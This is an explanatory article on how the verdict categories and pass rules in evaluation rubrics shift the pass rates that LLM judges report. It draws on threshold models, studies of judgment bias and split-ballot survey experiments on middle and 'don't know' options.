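# How the categories in evaluation rubrics shift LLM judges' pass rates

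## Verdict categories, pass rules and pass rates

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another AI system. Developers use judges for work that a simple program cannot mark, such as a research report or an answer to a medical question, where good responses can be worded in many ways. The judge reads the task, the output and a rubric (a scoring guide), then returns a verdict the rubric allows, such as "satisfied", "partly satisfied" or "not satisfied". Software converts the verdicts into a number, often the share of outputs that passed.

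The pass rate is the share of outputs that receive a passing verdict. It depends on the quality of the outputs, which verdicts the judge could choose from, and which of those verdicts count as a pass. Two teams can therefore grade the same outputs with the same judge and report quite different pass rates, even if neither makes a mistake.

Cost explains much of the appeal of LLM judges. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) describe expert human graders as the gold standard but slow and expensive. They describe older automatic methods, such as string matching, as cheap but unreliable when the phrasing changes. They also distinguish pairwise grading, in which the judge picks the better of two responses, from pointwise grading, in which it scores one response alone. A pass rate needs pointwise grading, because knowing which response is better does not show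 whether either is good enough.

### From one answer to a pass rate

A rubric contains one or more criteria, each stating something to look for in an output. It also contains a category set, which is all the verdicts the judge may give, with their labels and definitions. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, instead uses "rubric" to mean a single requirement, so it has 4,014 rubrics.

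In Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the judge's prompt has four main parts: the original question, the criterion, the answer under test and the grading instructions. UK AISI's *Model Grading* gives a simple example of a criterion, "The answer should name Paris as the capital of France." By default, the judge writes out its reasoning and ends with a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect, which Inspect extracts.

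*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) includes a judge prompt with four verdicts: meets, partially meets, missing and contradicts. One criterion in the prompt, for a question about a plant, requires the species name *Daviesia longifolia*. An answer with the full name meets the requirement. If an answer gives only the genus, *Daviesia*, a judge that follows the prompt's definitions would choose "partially meets", which includes answers that address a requirement but aren't specific enough.

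"Partially meets" is a middle category between clear success and clear failure. Whether an answer with this verdict passes depends on the pass rule, which turns each verdict into a pass, a fail or a score. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers, 60 as "meets", 25 as "partially meets" and 15 as "missing" or "contradicts". Three common pass rules give three different results for these verdicts.

| Pass rule | Value of the middle category | Reported rate |
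|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 0 (fail) | 60% |
| Half credit | 0.5 | 72.5% |
| Lenient rule | 1 (pass) | 85% |

If vᵢ is the verdict on item i and g is the pass rule, the pass rate over n items is [g(v₁) + g(v₂) + … + g(vₙ)] / n. An item can be a whole answer or a single criterion applied to an answer. *LifeSearch* attaches about 20 requirements to each task, so one long report produces about 20 items. Many benchmarks give important criteria more weight, so their pass rates are weighted averages.

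Half credit makes "pass rate" slightly misleading, since the result is an average score rather than a count of passes. This is not always clear from a metric's published name. As UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* explains, Inspect by default converts a correct answer to 1, a partially correct one to 0.5, and an incorrect or absent one to 0, and its "accuracy" metric averages those values. In the plant example, a run with only 60 fully correct answers in 100 would have an accuracy of 72.5%.

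### What a shift in the rate costs

Pass rates are most visible in benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare systems. A 25-point difference between pass rules could easily be larger than the difference between two competing systems, yet readers usually assume that two benchmark scores measure the same thing.

Companies also use evaluation results to decide what to release. In a pipeline Microsoft describes, a new version of an AI agent moves to the next stage only after it passes a set of evaluations, including one for the quality of its answers. If such a test required a pass rate of 80%, the system in the plant example would advance under the lenient rule but not under the other two.

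Verdicts used in training shape the model itself, because reinforcement learning makes outputs with high rewards more likely. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes a version for open-ended tasks in which an LLM judge checks a response against each criterion and software combines the judgments into one reward. The judge in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a yes or a no on each criterion, and each criterion has a weight. If the reward instead gives half credit for partial work, training favors the genus-only answer over a wrong one. This may help a weak model improve, but it also rewards the model for stopping at the genus. Under a strict rule, the genus-only answer earns the same reward as no answer. The better rule depends on what the developer wants the model to learn, and the choice is easy to overlook in a line of scoring code.

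### Common category sets

The smallest category set has two verdicts, such as yes and no. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the judge receives a task context and one criterion and returns a 1 or a 0. A yes/no set has no middle category, so the instructions often determine which verdict partial work receives. In the judge prompt from *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a criterion with several parts receives "true" only if the response meets all of them, so a response that meets three parts out of four receives "false".

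Three-level sets include a verdict for partial work. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) grades research reports using "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied". Each criterion concerns a relationship between two subjects, so a report that mentions both but barely explains the connection might count as partially satisfying it. Under the paper's strict rule, only "satisfied" earns a 1. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three labels but gives half credit in its main score. Readers therefore need to know the scoring rule as well as the categories to interpret a result.

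Numerical scales add more levels and need a pass threshold. Microsoft's *General purpose evaluators* uses scores from 1 to 5 and by default passes anything at 3, the midpoint, or above. In one sample output, the question is where Marie Curie was born, and the judge gives the response a 3 for relevance with the explanation that it "does not fully answer the QUERY". The recorded result is "pass". The judge's explanation is wrong, because the response does name Warsaw. But the pass rule depends only on the score, so a response that really did leave the question half answered would also pass with a 3.

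The same quality can come with more than one category set. Groundedness, the degree to which a response sticks to the source documents supplied with it, appears in two forms in Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)*. One evaluator gives a score from 1 to 5 with a pass threshold of 3. The other gives "true" only if the sources support all of the content. (The second evaluator runs on a separate service, so a difference between their pass rates would not come from the categories alone.)

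A fourth kind of set lets the judge abstain. Autorubric, software for grading with LLM judges, offers "met", "unmet" and "cannot assess". In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) reserve "cannot assess" for cases such as a missing attachment or garbled text, and their prompt tells the judge to use it rarely. The software has four settings for how the pass rule handles this verdict: skip the criterion, score it as zero, give it partial credit, or treat it as a failure.

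Skipping changes the denominator of the pass rate. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives a related example with four samples: one correct, one incorrect, one lost to a scoring error, and one with an unreadable judge's verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it counts only the first two samples. If the evaluator had treated the other two as failures, the accuracy would have been 0.25. Evaluators face the same choice between excluding "cannot assess" verdicts and counting them as failures, although the judge chose those verdicts.

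### The scoring effect and the response effect

A change to a rubric can move the pass rate in two ways. In the scoring effect, the verdicts stay the same and only the pass rule changes. The move from 60% to 85% in the plant example is purely a scoring effect, because the judge graded each answer once and the evaluator then counted 25 of the verdicts differently. In the response effect, the judge reaches different verdicts because its options have changed. If the only options are "yes" and "no", a judge might say "yes" to the genus-only answer. If "partially meets" is also available, the judge might choose that instead, and it might also choose it for some answers that it would otherwise have failed.

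Scoring effects and response effects require different evidence. An evaluator who has kept the original verdicts can calculate a scoring effect exactly, without calling the judge again. Huang and colleagues, for example, keep their three-level verdicts and convert them to 0 or 1 afterwards, so they could apply another pass rule to the same verdicts. Some software also keeps the two steps separate. In OpenAI's *Graders*, the specification for a labeling judge has one field for the labels the judge may assign and another for the labels that count as passing, so editing the second field changes the score without changing the judge's options. To measure a response effect, the evaluator must have the judge grade the items again with different options, because the original verdicts don't show how it would have graded them.

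Results described as "binary" can come from two different procedures. An evaluator can give the judge two options, or give it three and merge two of them later. Only the first procedure forces the judge to either pass or fail a half-finished answer. *Dr.Credit* (2026) reports results on the *ResearchRubrics* benchmark from binary judgments, and anyone comparing those results with other scores on the benchmark would need to know which procedure produced each score.

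The two effects often occur together. Inspect's "partial_credit" setting, which is off by default, tells the judge that it may award partial credit to answers that come close, and the default metrics score those verdicts at 0.5. If accuracy changes when the setting is turned on, the new option may have changed the judge's decisions, the 0.5 value may have changed the arithmetic, or both. An evaluator can partly separate these effects by re-scoring the run with the setting on, counting partial credit first as 0 and then as 1. The difference between these two scores comes only from the pass rule. The difference between either score and that of the run with the setting off also reflects changes in the verdicts.

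Even then, some of those changes may be due to chance. UK AISI notes that judges often run with settings that introduce randomness, so grades on borderline answers can differ from one run to the next. Rerunning the original version shows how much difference to expect when the rubric stays the same.

The separation also requires that the judge not be told what each verdict is worth. In the experiments of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no judge is shown the number that the software attaches to an option, so changing the number cannot influence the verdict. In the reward system of *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), however, the judge itself returns a credit of 0, 0.5 or 1 for criteria that need judgment. An evaluator could still convert each 0.5 to a 0 afterwards, but the judge would have returned it as half credit. The judge might have used that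 verdict more or less often if the instructions had described it as a fail.

### When a category becomes a loophole

A loophole category is one that counts as passing but contains many items that would fail under the intended standard. The intended standard is what the evaluator wants a pass to mean, whether or not the rubric expresses it well.

A middle category can be large without letting unacceptable answers pass. In the plant example, 25 of the 100 answers received "partially meets". Under the strict rule, none of them passes, though this rule can fail acceptable work. Under the lenient rule, all 25 pass, and whether that is a problem depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The genus may be enough for gardeners who want a rough identification. In a botanical survey that records species, every genus-only answer is a failure counted as a pass.

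Real middle categories usually hold a mixture of answers that deserve to pass and answers that don't. Suppose that the judge's other verdicts are all correct, and that 20 of the 25 middle answers fall short of the intended standard. The true pass rate is then 65%. The lenient rule gives 85% because it passes those 20 answers, while the strict rule gives 60%, which is much closer. If only 5 of the 25 fall short, the true rate is 80% and the lenient rule is closer. The judge's verdict counts are the same in both cases, so somebody has to examine the middle answers to find out how many deserve to pass.

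Half credit limits the error but does not remove it. It gives a pass rate of 72.5% whether 20 or 5 of the 25 answers in the middle category are inadequate, although the true rate is 65% in the first case and 80% in the second. Half credit gives the right total only when about half of the middle category deserves to pass, and an evaluator has no reason to assume that in advance.

A top category can also be a loophole if its definition is loose, such as "addresses the topic", because it may include a good deal of poor work. If the pass rule skips items marked "cannot assess", they never count as passes, so that category doesn't meet the definition of a loophole. It can still inflate the pass rate when the judge uses it for answers that should have failed. With 60 passes, 20 fails and 20 skipped items, the reported rate is 75%. If all 20 skipped items should have failed, the correct rate is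 60%.

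## A threshold model of how a category moves the pass rate

A simple model shows how much an added category can move the pass rate. Suppose an LLM judge places each answer on a line by its perceived quality. Cut points divide the line into intervals, one for each verdict category, and each answer receives the verdict for the interval it falls in. Two categories need one cut point, with passes above it and fails below, and a third category needs a second cut point.

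Threshold models come from research on exams and rating scales, and several groups now fit them to LLM judges. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) combines the scores of several judges by giving each judge its own ordered cuts. Quality in this model follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A lenient judge has low cuts, so the same rating from two judges can indicate different quality.

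These models also include noise. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) write the chance that an answer of quality θ gets a verdict at or above a given cut β as 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β))). Here α measures how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones. An answer exactly at the cut has a 50% chance of the higher verdict. With α = 2, an answer half a unit above the cut has a 73% chance. To simplify the arithmetic, the calculations below leave out the noise and hold the cuts fixed when the options change.

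### Three places for a middle category

Suppose answer quality follows a standard normal distribution and answers above a single cut at 0 pass, so the pass rate is 50%. If the evaluator adds "partly satisfied" to the rubric, the effect on the pass rate depends on which answers fall into the new category.

The new verdict might cover borderline cases on both sides of the old cut, say from −0.5 to 0.5. If the rubric reserves it for near misses, it might cover only former fails, from −0.5 to 0. If the rubric defines it as something like "meets the requirement with minor flaws", it might cover only former passes, from 0 to 0.5.

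| Position of the middle category | Full pass | Middle | Strict rule | Half credit | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 (both sides) | 30.9% | 38.3% | 30.9% | 50.0% | 69.1% |
| −0.5 to 0 (former fails) | 50.0% | 19.1% | 50.0% | 59.6% | 69.1% |
| 0 to 0.5 (former passes) | 30.9% | 19.1% | 30.9% | 40.4% | 50.0% |

The reported pass rate ranges from 30.9% to 69.1%, even though the answers are the same in every row. The strict rate depends only on the cut between "satisfied" and "partly satisfied", and the lenient rate only on the cut between "partly satisfied" and "not satisfied". If an evaluator counts partial work as a pass, defining "satisfied" more carefully does not affect the pass rate.

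When the category contains only former fails, giving them half credit raises the pass rate by 9.6 points, even though the number of full passes doesn't change.

### What the change in the rate adds up to

To see where a change in the pass rate comes from, compare the verdicts on the same items under the old and new category sets. Let a be the share that passes under both, b the share that moves from pass to fail, and c the share that moves from fail to pass. The old rate is a + b and the new rate is a + c, so:

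change in pass rate = c − b

The change in the pass rate equals the share of answers that moved from fail into passing categories minus the share that moved from pass into failing ones. This is arithmetic, so it holds for any judge, whether or not cuts on a line describe its behavior. In the first row of the table, the lenient rule moves 19.1% of the answers from fail to pass and none the other way, so the rate rises by 19.1 points. The strict rule moves answers only from pass to fail, so the rate falls.

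Under half credit, each move changes the average in proportion to the change in the answer's value. In the first row, 19.1% of the answers gain half a point and another 19.1% lose half a point. The average stays the same, although 38.3% of the answers now have a different score. An evaluator who compares only the two averages would conclude that the new category made no difference.

If p is the share of full passes and m is the share of middle verdicts, the pass rate is p under the strict rule and p + m under the lenient rule. The pass-rule range, the interval between these two rates, therefore has width m. In the plant example, it was 25 points wide, from 60% to 85%. An evaluator can count the middle verdicts in any saved run to find the most that the choice of pass rule could change the pass rate.

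If the cuts are fixed and the old cut lies inside the new middle interval or at its edge, the two-category pass rate must fall within the pass-rule range, which arithmetic alone does not guarantee. In the table, 50% is in the middle of the range in the first row, at the bottom in the second and at the top in the third. Now suppose a judge passes 75% of a set of answers when it can only say yes or no, but has a pass-rule range of 40% to 65% on the same answers with three options. At least 10% of the answers must have moved from a pass to a clear fail. Adding the option then did more than move borderline cases into the middle category, and the evaluator should check whether the wording of the other categories also changed, or whether rerunning the original rubric produces swings of that size.

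The shares from a single run can't test the model, because two cuts can reproduce any three shares. Cuts at −1.04 and −0.25 give the plant example's shares of 60, 25 and 15 percent, but this fit isn't evidence that the judge works this way. Testing the model requires verdicts on the same items under more than one category set.

### Why weaker systems can gain more

Two systems graded with the same rubric have different quality distributions, so the same cuts put different shares of their answers in each category. In the table below, the middle category runs from −0.5 to 0, draws only on former fails, and counts as a pass. The table shows four systems whose answers have the same spread but different average quality.

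| Average quality | Pass rate with two categories | Pass rate with a passing middle category | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 50.0% | 19.1 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 19.1 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 93.3% | 9.2 |

Each system gains the share of its answers that are near misses. The strongest system gains little because it has few failing answers to convert. The weakest also gains little, since most of its answers are too poor to reach the lower cut. Systems in between gain the most. As a result, the gap between the system at −0.5 and the one at 1 shrinks from 53.3 points to 43.3, and a reader might think the weaker system has partly caught up.

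The new category can change the order of systems whose quality differs in spread, but not of systems that differ only in average quality. For example, a plant-identification system that nearly always gets the genus right but often misses the species might have an average quality of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With two categories, it passes 36.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a system whose quality follows a standard normal distribution. When near misses also count, the first system's pass rate rises to 90.9% and the second's to 69.1%. A leaderboard would show that the systems had swapped places, but not that the new category was the reason.

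Lowering all the cuts by half a unit changes a pass rate exactly as much as raising the quality of every answer by half a unit, so a pass rate alone cannot show whether the judge is lenient or the system is good. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a model with a separate term for each judge's severity, so that a system does not outrank another just because its judge is more lenient. The model also allows unequal spacing between cuts, whereas half credit gives the step from "not satisfied" to "partly satisfied" the same value as the step from there to "satisfied". According to the paper, leaderboards that treat ordered verdicts as evenly spaced numbers can get the direction of an effect wrong, and collecting more data doesn't fix this.

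### When judgments depend on the options listed

Suppose an evaluator divides "pass" into "good" and "adequate" and counts both as passes. If the cut between "adequate" and "fail" stays at 0, the pass rate doesn't change, because the new cut, at 0.5 for example, only divides the passes. Three older accounts of human judgment predict that the cut at 0 will move, or that judges will choose options for reasons other than quality.

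The first is partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that when people estimate the probabilities of a list of events, their estimates lean toward an equal share for each event. They suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. For example, people's estimates of the chance that Sunday will be the hottest day next week depend on how the question is worded. When asked how likely Sunday is to be hotter than any other day, they tend to consider two possibilities, and their answers lean toward 1/2. When asked how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday, they tend to consider seven, and their answers lean toward 1/7.

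*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* turns this idea into a model in which a judged probability is a weighted mix of the evidence for an event and an equal share. For one event on a list of n, a version with weight w on the evidence s is:

judged probability = w × s + (1 − w) × 1/n

If a borderline answer has equal evidence for pass and fail, and w is 0.7, the judged probability of a pass with two labels is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1/2, or 50%. Splitting "pass" into two labels, for three in total, raises the equal-share part from 1/2 to 2/3 and the probability to 55%. The increase is five points for every answer, good or bad, because only the equal-share part has changed. Splitting "fail" instead would lower the probability to 45%.

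Partition dependence gives a clear prediction for a judge's probabilities but not for its verdicts, because an LLM judge usually returns one label and the verdict depends on how it picks that label. A judge that picked labels at random in proportion to these probabilities would pass the borderline answer 55% of the time. A judge that always returned the most likely label could instead pass fewer answers when a passing label is added. Suppose a slightly better answer has s = 0.6 for a pass. With two labels, "pass" wins by 57% to 43%. If the evidence for a pass is divided evenly between "good" and "adequate", each gets 31% and "fail" gets 38%, so the judge now fails the answer even though the two passing labels total 62%.

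Fox and Clemen found the bias even among leading experts in decision analysis, though it weakened as people knew more about the subject. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) describes Ding and Feldman's replication of earlier experiments on the effect, with 603 US participants. The bias appeared in most of the scenarios, but seven of the eleven effects were smaller than in the original work and two were indistinguishable from zero. If LLM judges behave similarly, an extra label should matter most when the judge has little information to use, such as when the criterion is vague or the subject is unfamiliar.

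According to range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci set out in 1965, people rate an item relative to the others they have seen. They tend to divide the range from the worst item to the best into equal intervals, one per category, but they also tend to use every category about equally often. Their ratings are a compromise between these two tendencies.

With one passing label and one failing label, both tendencies put the cut in the middle of a symmetric distribution, so 50% of answers pass. Adding a second passing label raises the pass rate. If quality runs from −3 to 3, equal intervals leave only the lowest third of the range for "fail", which puts the cut at −1 and passes 84% of answers. Equal use of the labels would pass two thirds. Giving the two tendencies equal weight puts the cut at about −0.6 and passes about 73%. This rise of about 23 points is much larger than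 the five-point shift in the previous example, though both sizes come from illustrative weights. The theory also assumes that the judge has other items for comparison, so it applies most directly when several answers share a prompt, and much less clearly when the judge grades each answer alone.

The compromise effect is the tendency of an option to be chosen more often when it lies between two others. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, had 372 students choose between products that were better on one feature but worse on another. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% risk of repair received 26% of the choices when it was at one end of a set of three, and 48% when it was between a simpler, more reliable model and a more complex, less reliable one. Across all the products, options gained an average of 17.5 percentage points when they were in the middle, and the gain was statistically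 significant in nine of eleven cases.

Some of Simonson's sets included a battery that students could read about but could not choose. It still increased the share of students who chose the battery next to it, from 40% to 66% in one case. Similarly, an extreme verdict in a rubric, such as "perfect", might make the verdict beside it look moderate even if the judge almost never uses the extreme one.

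If the evaluator splits "pass" into "good" and "adequate", "adequate" is the middle option and should take answers from both "good" and "fail". By the identity above, only the answers taken from "fail" raise the pass rate, because those taken from "good" had already passed. Simonson also discusses an opposing tendency, the substitution effect, in which a new option takes share mainly from the one it most resembles. Here that would be "good", so the pass rate would hardly change. If the evaluator splits "fail" instead, the middle option is a failing verdict, and the compromise effect should lower the pass rate.

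Simonson thought that people favor the middle because it is easy to defend, and expected a stronger effect among students who might have to justify their choices to the class. The effect was stronger for these students in a pilot with 147 students, but in the main study the difference was only 2.6 points. Many LLM judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and these results don't settle whether that would strengthen the effect. Survey researchers also suggest that people choose the middle because of satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough.

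Some evidence suggests that language models show the compromise effect, though it doesn't come from grading. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports strong signs of the effect in GPT-4 and weaker signs in GPT-3.5, both now old models, when they chose between job candidates. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), most models, like most people, chose compromise options most often when a moral dilemma offered four courses of action. But a compromise may be the best way out of a dilemma, whereas "partly satisfied" is the wrong verdict for an answer that fully meets a criterion.

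### Where fixed cuts fail for LLM judges

The clearest evidence against a fixed line between verdicts comes from judges that grade many answers in one prompt to save money. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open-weight models grade the same 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. On two tasks, judging harm in social media comments and marking short student answers, moving an item to a new random batch changed 11–22% of the pass-or-fail decisions. Rewording the instruction or renaming the items changed far fewer. One model marked a correct science answer as correct when graded alone, partial in two batches and correct in a third, each time with high confidence. Somewhat larger models changed 6–15% of their decisions. On star ratings for reviews, a much clearer task, the five small models changed less than 4%.

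Some of these changes cancel out, as the identity allows, but not all of them are random. Even a majority vote over fifteen random batches disagreed with the verdicts on items graded alone in 8.4–17.8% of cases. This fits the general idea behind range-frequency theory, that the other items present affect a rating, but only loosely, because most of the variation came from the order of the other items and the position of the answer in the prompt. The main effect of which items shared the prompt accounted for only 11–22% of the variation.

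Xie and Alanwar keep the threshold model's fixed cut but let an answer's perceived quality vary with its surroundings. This version predicted how often majority votes over reordered batches would disagree to within one percentage point. In this model, even small changes in perceived quality can flip decisions because many answers lie close to the cut. With the cut at the median, surroundings that account for just 1% of the variance in perceived quality flip 4.5% of the decisions, and those that account for 10% flip 14.4%.

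Cuts may also differ between wordings of the same prompt, so Choi and colleagues fit a separate set for each version, including versions that differ only by typos, line breaks or synonyms. They also note that one judge might use all five scores on a five-point scale while another uses only 3, 4 and 5. With a pass threshold of 3, the default in Microsoft's evaluators, the second judge would pass everything because it never gives a 1 or 2.

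A category may also have no interval of its own. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) had nine LLMs rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, most with five ordered responses, and estimated the point at which a rater becomes as likely to choose each response as the one below it. On a well-ordered scale, these points rise from one response to the next, as they did for four questions, including those on sentiment and respect. The questions on insult and status each had one step out of order, and those on dehumanization, violence and genocide had no overall order.

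When two neighboring points are out of order, the response between them is not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. This does not prove that the judge has misunderstood the scale, because a narrow category and a noisy rater can produce the same pattern even if the underlying cuts are in the right order. But it does mean that the evaluator can learn little from the verdict about where an item lies. Agreement between judges does not reveal the problem. The nine models agreed fairly well on the violence question, scoring 0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

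Sachdeva and Boudol suggest merging adjacent responses when only one or two steps are out of order. For a pass rate, merging "partly satisfied" into "satisfied" is equivalent to the lenient rule, and merging it into "not satisfied" is equivalent to the strict rule.

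## Survey experiments on middle and "don't know" options

Since at least the 1940s, survey researchers have studied how adding a middle category to a question changes the answers, because every pollster has to decide whether to offer a neutral option. They usually run split-ballot experiments, in which they divide a sample at random, give each group a different version of a question, and compare the answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference too large to be due to chance must come from the change in the question.

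A split ballot compares groups of people who each answer only one version, so it shows the net change in each answer's share but not how many people would have moved in each direction. It also can't show which version is better. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that opinions, unlike facts, have no outside record to check against, so researchers can only test whether two versions agree. Evaluators of AI systems can measure movement in each direction by having an LLM judge grade the same items under both category sets in separate calls, then building a transition table that shows each item's verdict under both sets.

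### Offering a middle position

In 1980, Stanley Presser and Howard Schuman published some of the best-known experiments on middle options. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2012) recount in *Middle alternatives revisited* that the topics included whether people were on the left or the right, whether marijuana laws should become more or less strict, and whether the US gave too much or too little foreign aid. Each question had two versions, only one of which offered a middle position, such as keeping the laws as they were. With the other version, interviewers still recorded a middle answer if someone volunteered one.

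According to Kalton and Schuman, offering a middle position raised the share of answers it received by 10 to 20 percentage points. *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions* (Kalton, Roberts and Holt, 1980) reports experiments with larger increases, between 15 and 49 points.

In Presser and Schuman's experiments, and in earlier ones with three options, the extra middle answers came from the two sides in proportion to their size, so the balance between people for and against a proposal stayed about the same.

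A proportional loss is often reassuring to an opinion researcher because it leaves the ratio between the two sides unchanged. If 60% of people favor a proposal and 40% oppose it, a middle option that takes a fifth of each side leaves 48% in favor and 32% opposed, which is still three to two. A pass rate, by contrast, depends on how the evaluator counts the 20% in the middle. The table below applies the same proportional loss to two AI systems whose pass rates under two categories are 60% and 90%.

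| How the middle category counts | System at 60% | System at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 60% | 90% |
| Strict rule | 48% | 72% |
| Half credit | 58% | 82% |
| Lenient rule | 68% | 92% |

If p is the old pass rate and m is the share of items that move to the middle, the strict rate is p(1 − m) and the lenient rate is p(1 − m) + m. The strict rule lowers the better system's rate more, because that system has more passes to lose, and the lenient rule raises the weaker system's rate more. Half credit pulls every rate toward 50%, so it barely changes the weaker system's rate and lowers the better system's by eight points. Only leaving the middle out preserves the old rates, and only when passes and fails lose the same proportion of items to the middle.

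If a judge sorted answers by fixed cutoffs on a quality scale, adding a middle category would not usually take the same share of passes and fails. If the quality of a system's answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and answers pass at 0 or above, a middle category from −0.5 to 0.5 would take 58% of the former fails but only 18% of the former passes, because most of the failing answers are close to the cutoff. If people answered survey questions this way, the less popular side of a lopsided question would lose a larger share of its supporters. The proportional losses in the surveys suggest that many people choose the middle for reasons other than being close to the boundary, or that opinions on these questions don't follow a bell curve.

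The pattern also has exceptions. The balance between the two sides shifted in two of the three experiments in which Kalton and colleagues used three options. Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response alternatives*, describe the evidence as mixed. They cite a 1987 series of experiments by George Bishop in which the middle option changed the conclusions a researcher would draw about the two sides, and they consider it an open question when each result occurs. An evaluator therefore can't assume that excluding the middle verdicts will give the pass rate that two categories would have produced.

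The sizes of these effects may not transfer to LLM judges either. Some people who heard only two options volunteered a middle answer anyway. A judge restricted to two labels can't do that, so adding a third label might change a larger share of its verdicts than the survey figures suggest.

### Offering "don't know"

Pollsters face a similar choice about whether to offer "don't know" as an answer. Interviewers normally accept it but don't offer it. Kalton and Schuman describe two ways to make it easier to say. The interviewer can include "no opinion" among the options, or can first ask whether the person has an opinion on the subject, which researchers call a full filter.

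Without a "no opinion" option, people often give opinions they can hardly have held before the interview. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws that few respondents, if any, would have heard of, and 30% gave a view. When the options included "no opinion", the figure fell to 10% or less. In other experiments, a full filter typically raised the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 points over the standard version. Bishop and his coauthors generally found similar increases, but the increase was much smaller for a very familiar topic and much larger for an unfamiliar one.

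The filter's wording also matters, with more people reporting no opinion when the interviewer asks whether they have "thought enough about the issue" to have one. Schwarz and Hippler argue that people infer from a demanding filter that the questions will be difficult and call for special knowledge, so they decline to answer. In one of their experiments, everyone who reported no opinion after a filter went on to answer a general question about the same issue. Their "don't know" was therefore not a fixed state, since they could answer once they saw how easy the question was.

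After the researchers excluded "don't know" answers, the remaining answers usually split about the same way with and without a filter. In some cases, though, the filter changed how strongly answers to different opinion questions correlated. As with a middle option, excluding a judge's "cannot assess" verdicts preserves its pass rate only if those verdicts would otherwise have been passes and fails in the same ratio as the rest.

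### What people mean by "neither"

A middle option may attract people with no leaning, who would otherwise have to pick a side, or people who lean one way but want to avoid deciding. Either group could produce the same percentages in a split ballot. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith also suspected that some people choose "neither agree nor disagree" because they have no opinion and would rather not admit it.

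They tested this by asking respondents what their answers had meant. In April and May 2008, interviewers in Britain put one of three questions to each of 3,113 people, chosen at random. One asked how satisfied people were with the performance of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. Another asked how important it was for Britain to be at the forefront of nanotechnology. The third asked whether the advantages of genetically modified (GM) food outweighed its dangers. Each question had five options, with "neither/nor" in the middle. "Don't know" was not on the card, but interviewers recorded it when someone said it.

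Anyone who chose the middle was then asked whether they didn't really have an opinion, had one "right in the middle", or neither of these. Most said they didn't really have an opinion (65% for the European Commission, 66% for nanotechnology and 53% for GM food). Those who picked "neither of these" explained their answer in their own words, and trained coders sorted the explanations. Most of these people also had no opinion, and often said they didn't know or lacked information. The table shows the results after this coding.

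| Question | Chose "neither/nor" | Of these: no opinion | Truly neutral | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 30% | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Nanotechnology | 12% | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| GM food | 27% | 69% | 26% | 5% |

Moving the hidden "don't knows" out of the middle category changes the measured public opinion considerably. On the European Commission question, 141 people were satisfied, 282 were dissatisfied, 312 chose the middle option and 294 said they didn't know. Excluding those who said they didn't know, 19% were satisfied. The figure rises to 29% when the 246 people who chose the middle option but turned out to have no opinion are also excluded, because the same 141 people are then a larger share of a smaller group.

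The reallocation also changed the estimated difference between men and women. In a statistical model of the original answers, men were significantly more positive about the Commission than women. After the reallocation, the difference fell by about 40% and was no longer statistically significant. Part of the loss of significance came from the smaller sample (479 people instead of 735), but a smaller sample alone would not be expected to shrink the estimate.

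An obvious remedy is to put "don't know" on the card, which Sturgis and his coauthors did for a random half of a new sample in October 2008. On the European Commission question, the option raised "don't know" answers from 24% to 31%, but the share choosing the middle hardly changed, going from 25% to 24%. The additional "don't knows" came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. On GM food, the option made almost no difference to the share choosing either answer. After the follow-up question, the share of truly neutral people was about the same in both halves. Adding a "cannot assess" verdict to a rubric may therefore not clear the uncertain cases out of "partly satisfied".

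A middle option is ambiguous partly because of its label. Someone with no view of the European Commission can accurately say they are neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with it. "The right amount" of foreign aid is a specific opinion, so a person with no opinion has less reason to choose it. Sturgis and colleagues recommend keeping a middle option, since some people really are neutral, but finding a label that fits only them. In a rubric, "partly satisfied" is also a specific judgment if it is defined by which part of the work must be present. An unlabeled 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 has no such definition, so a judge might give it both to mediocre answers and to answers it cannot assess.

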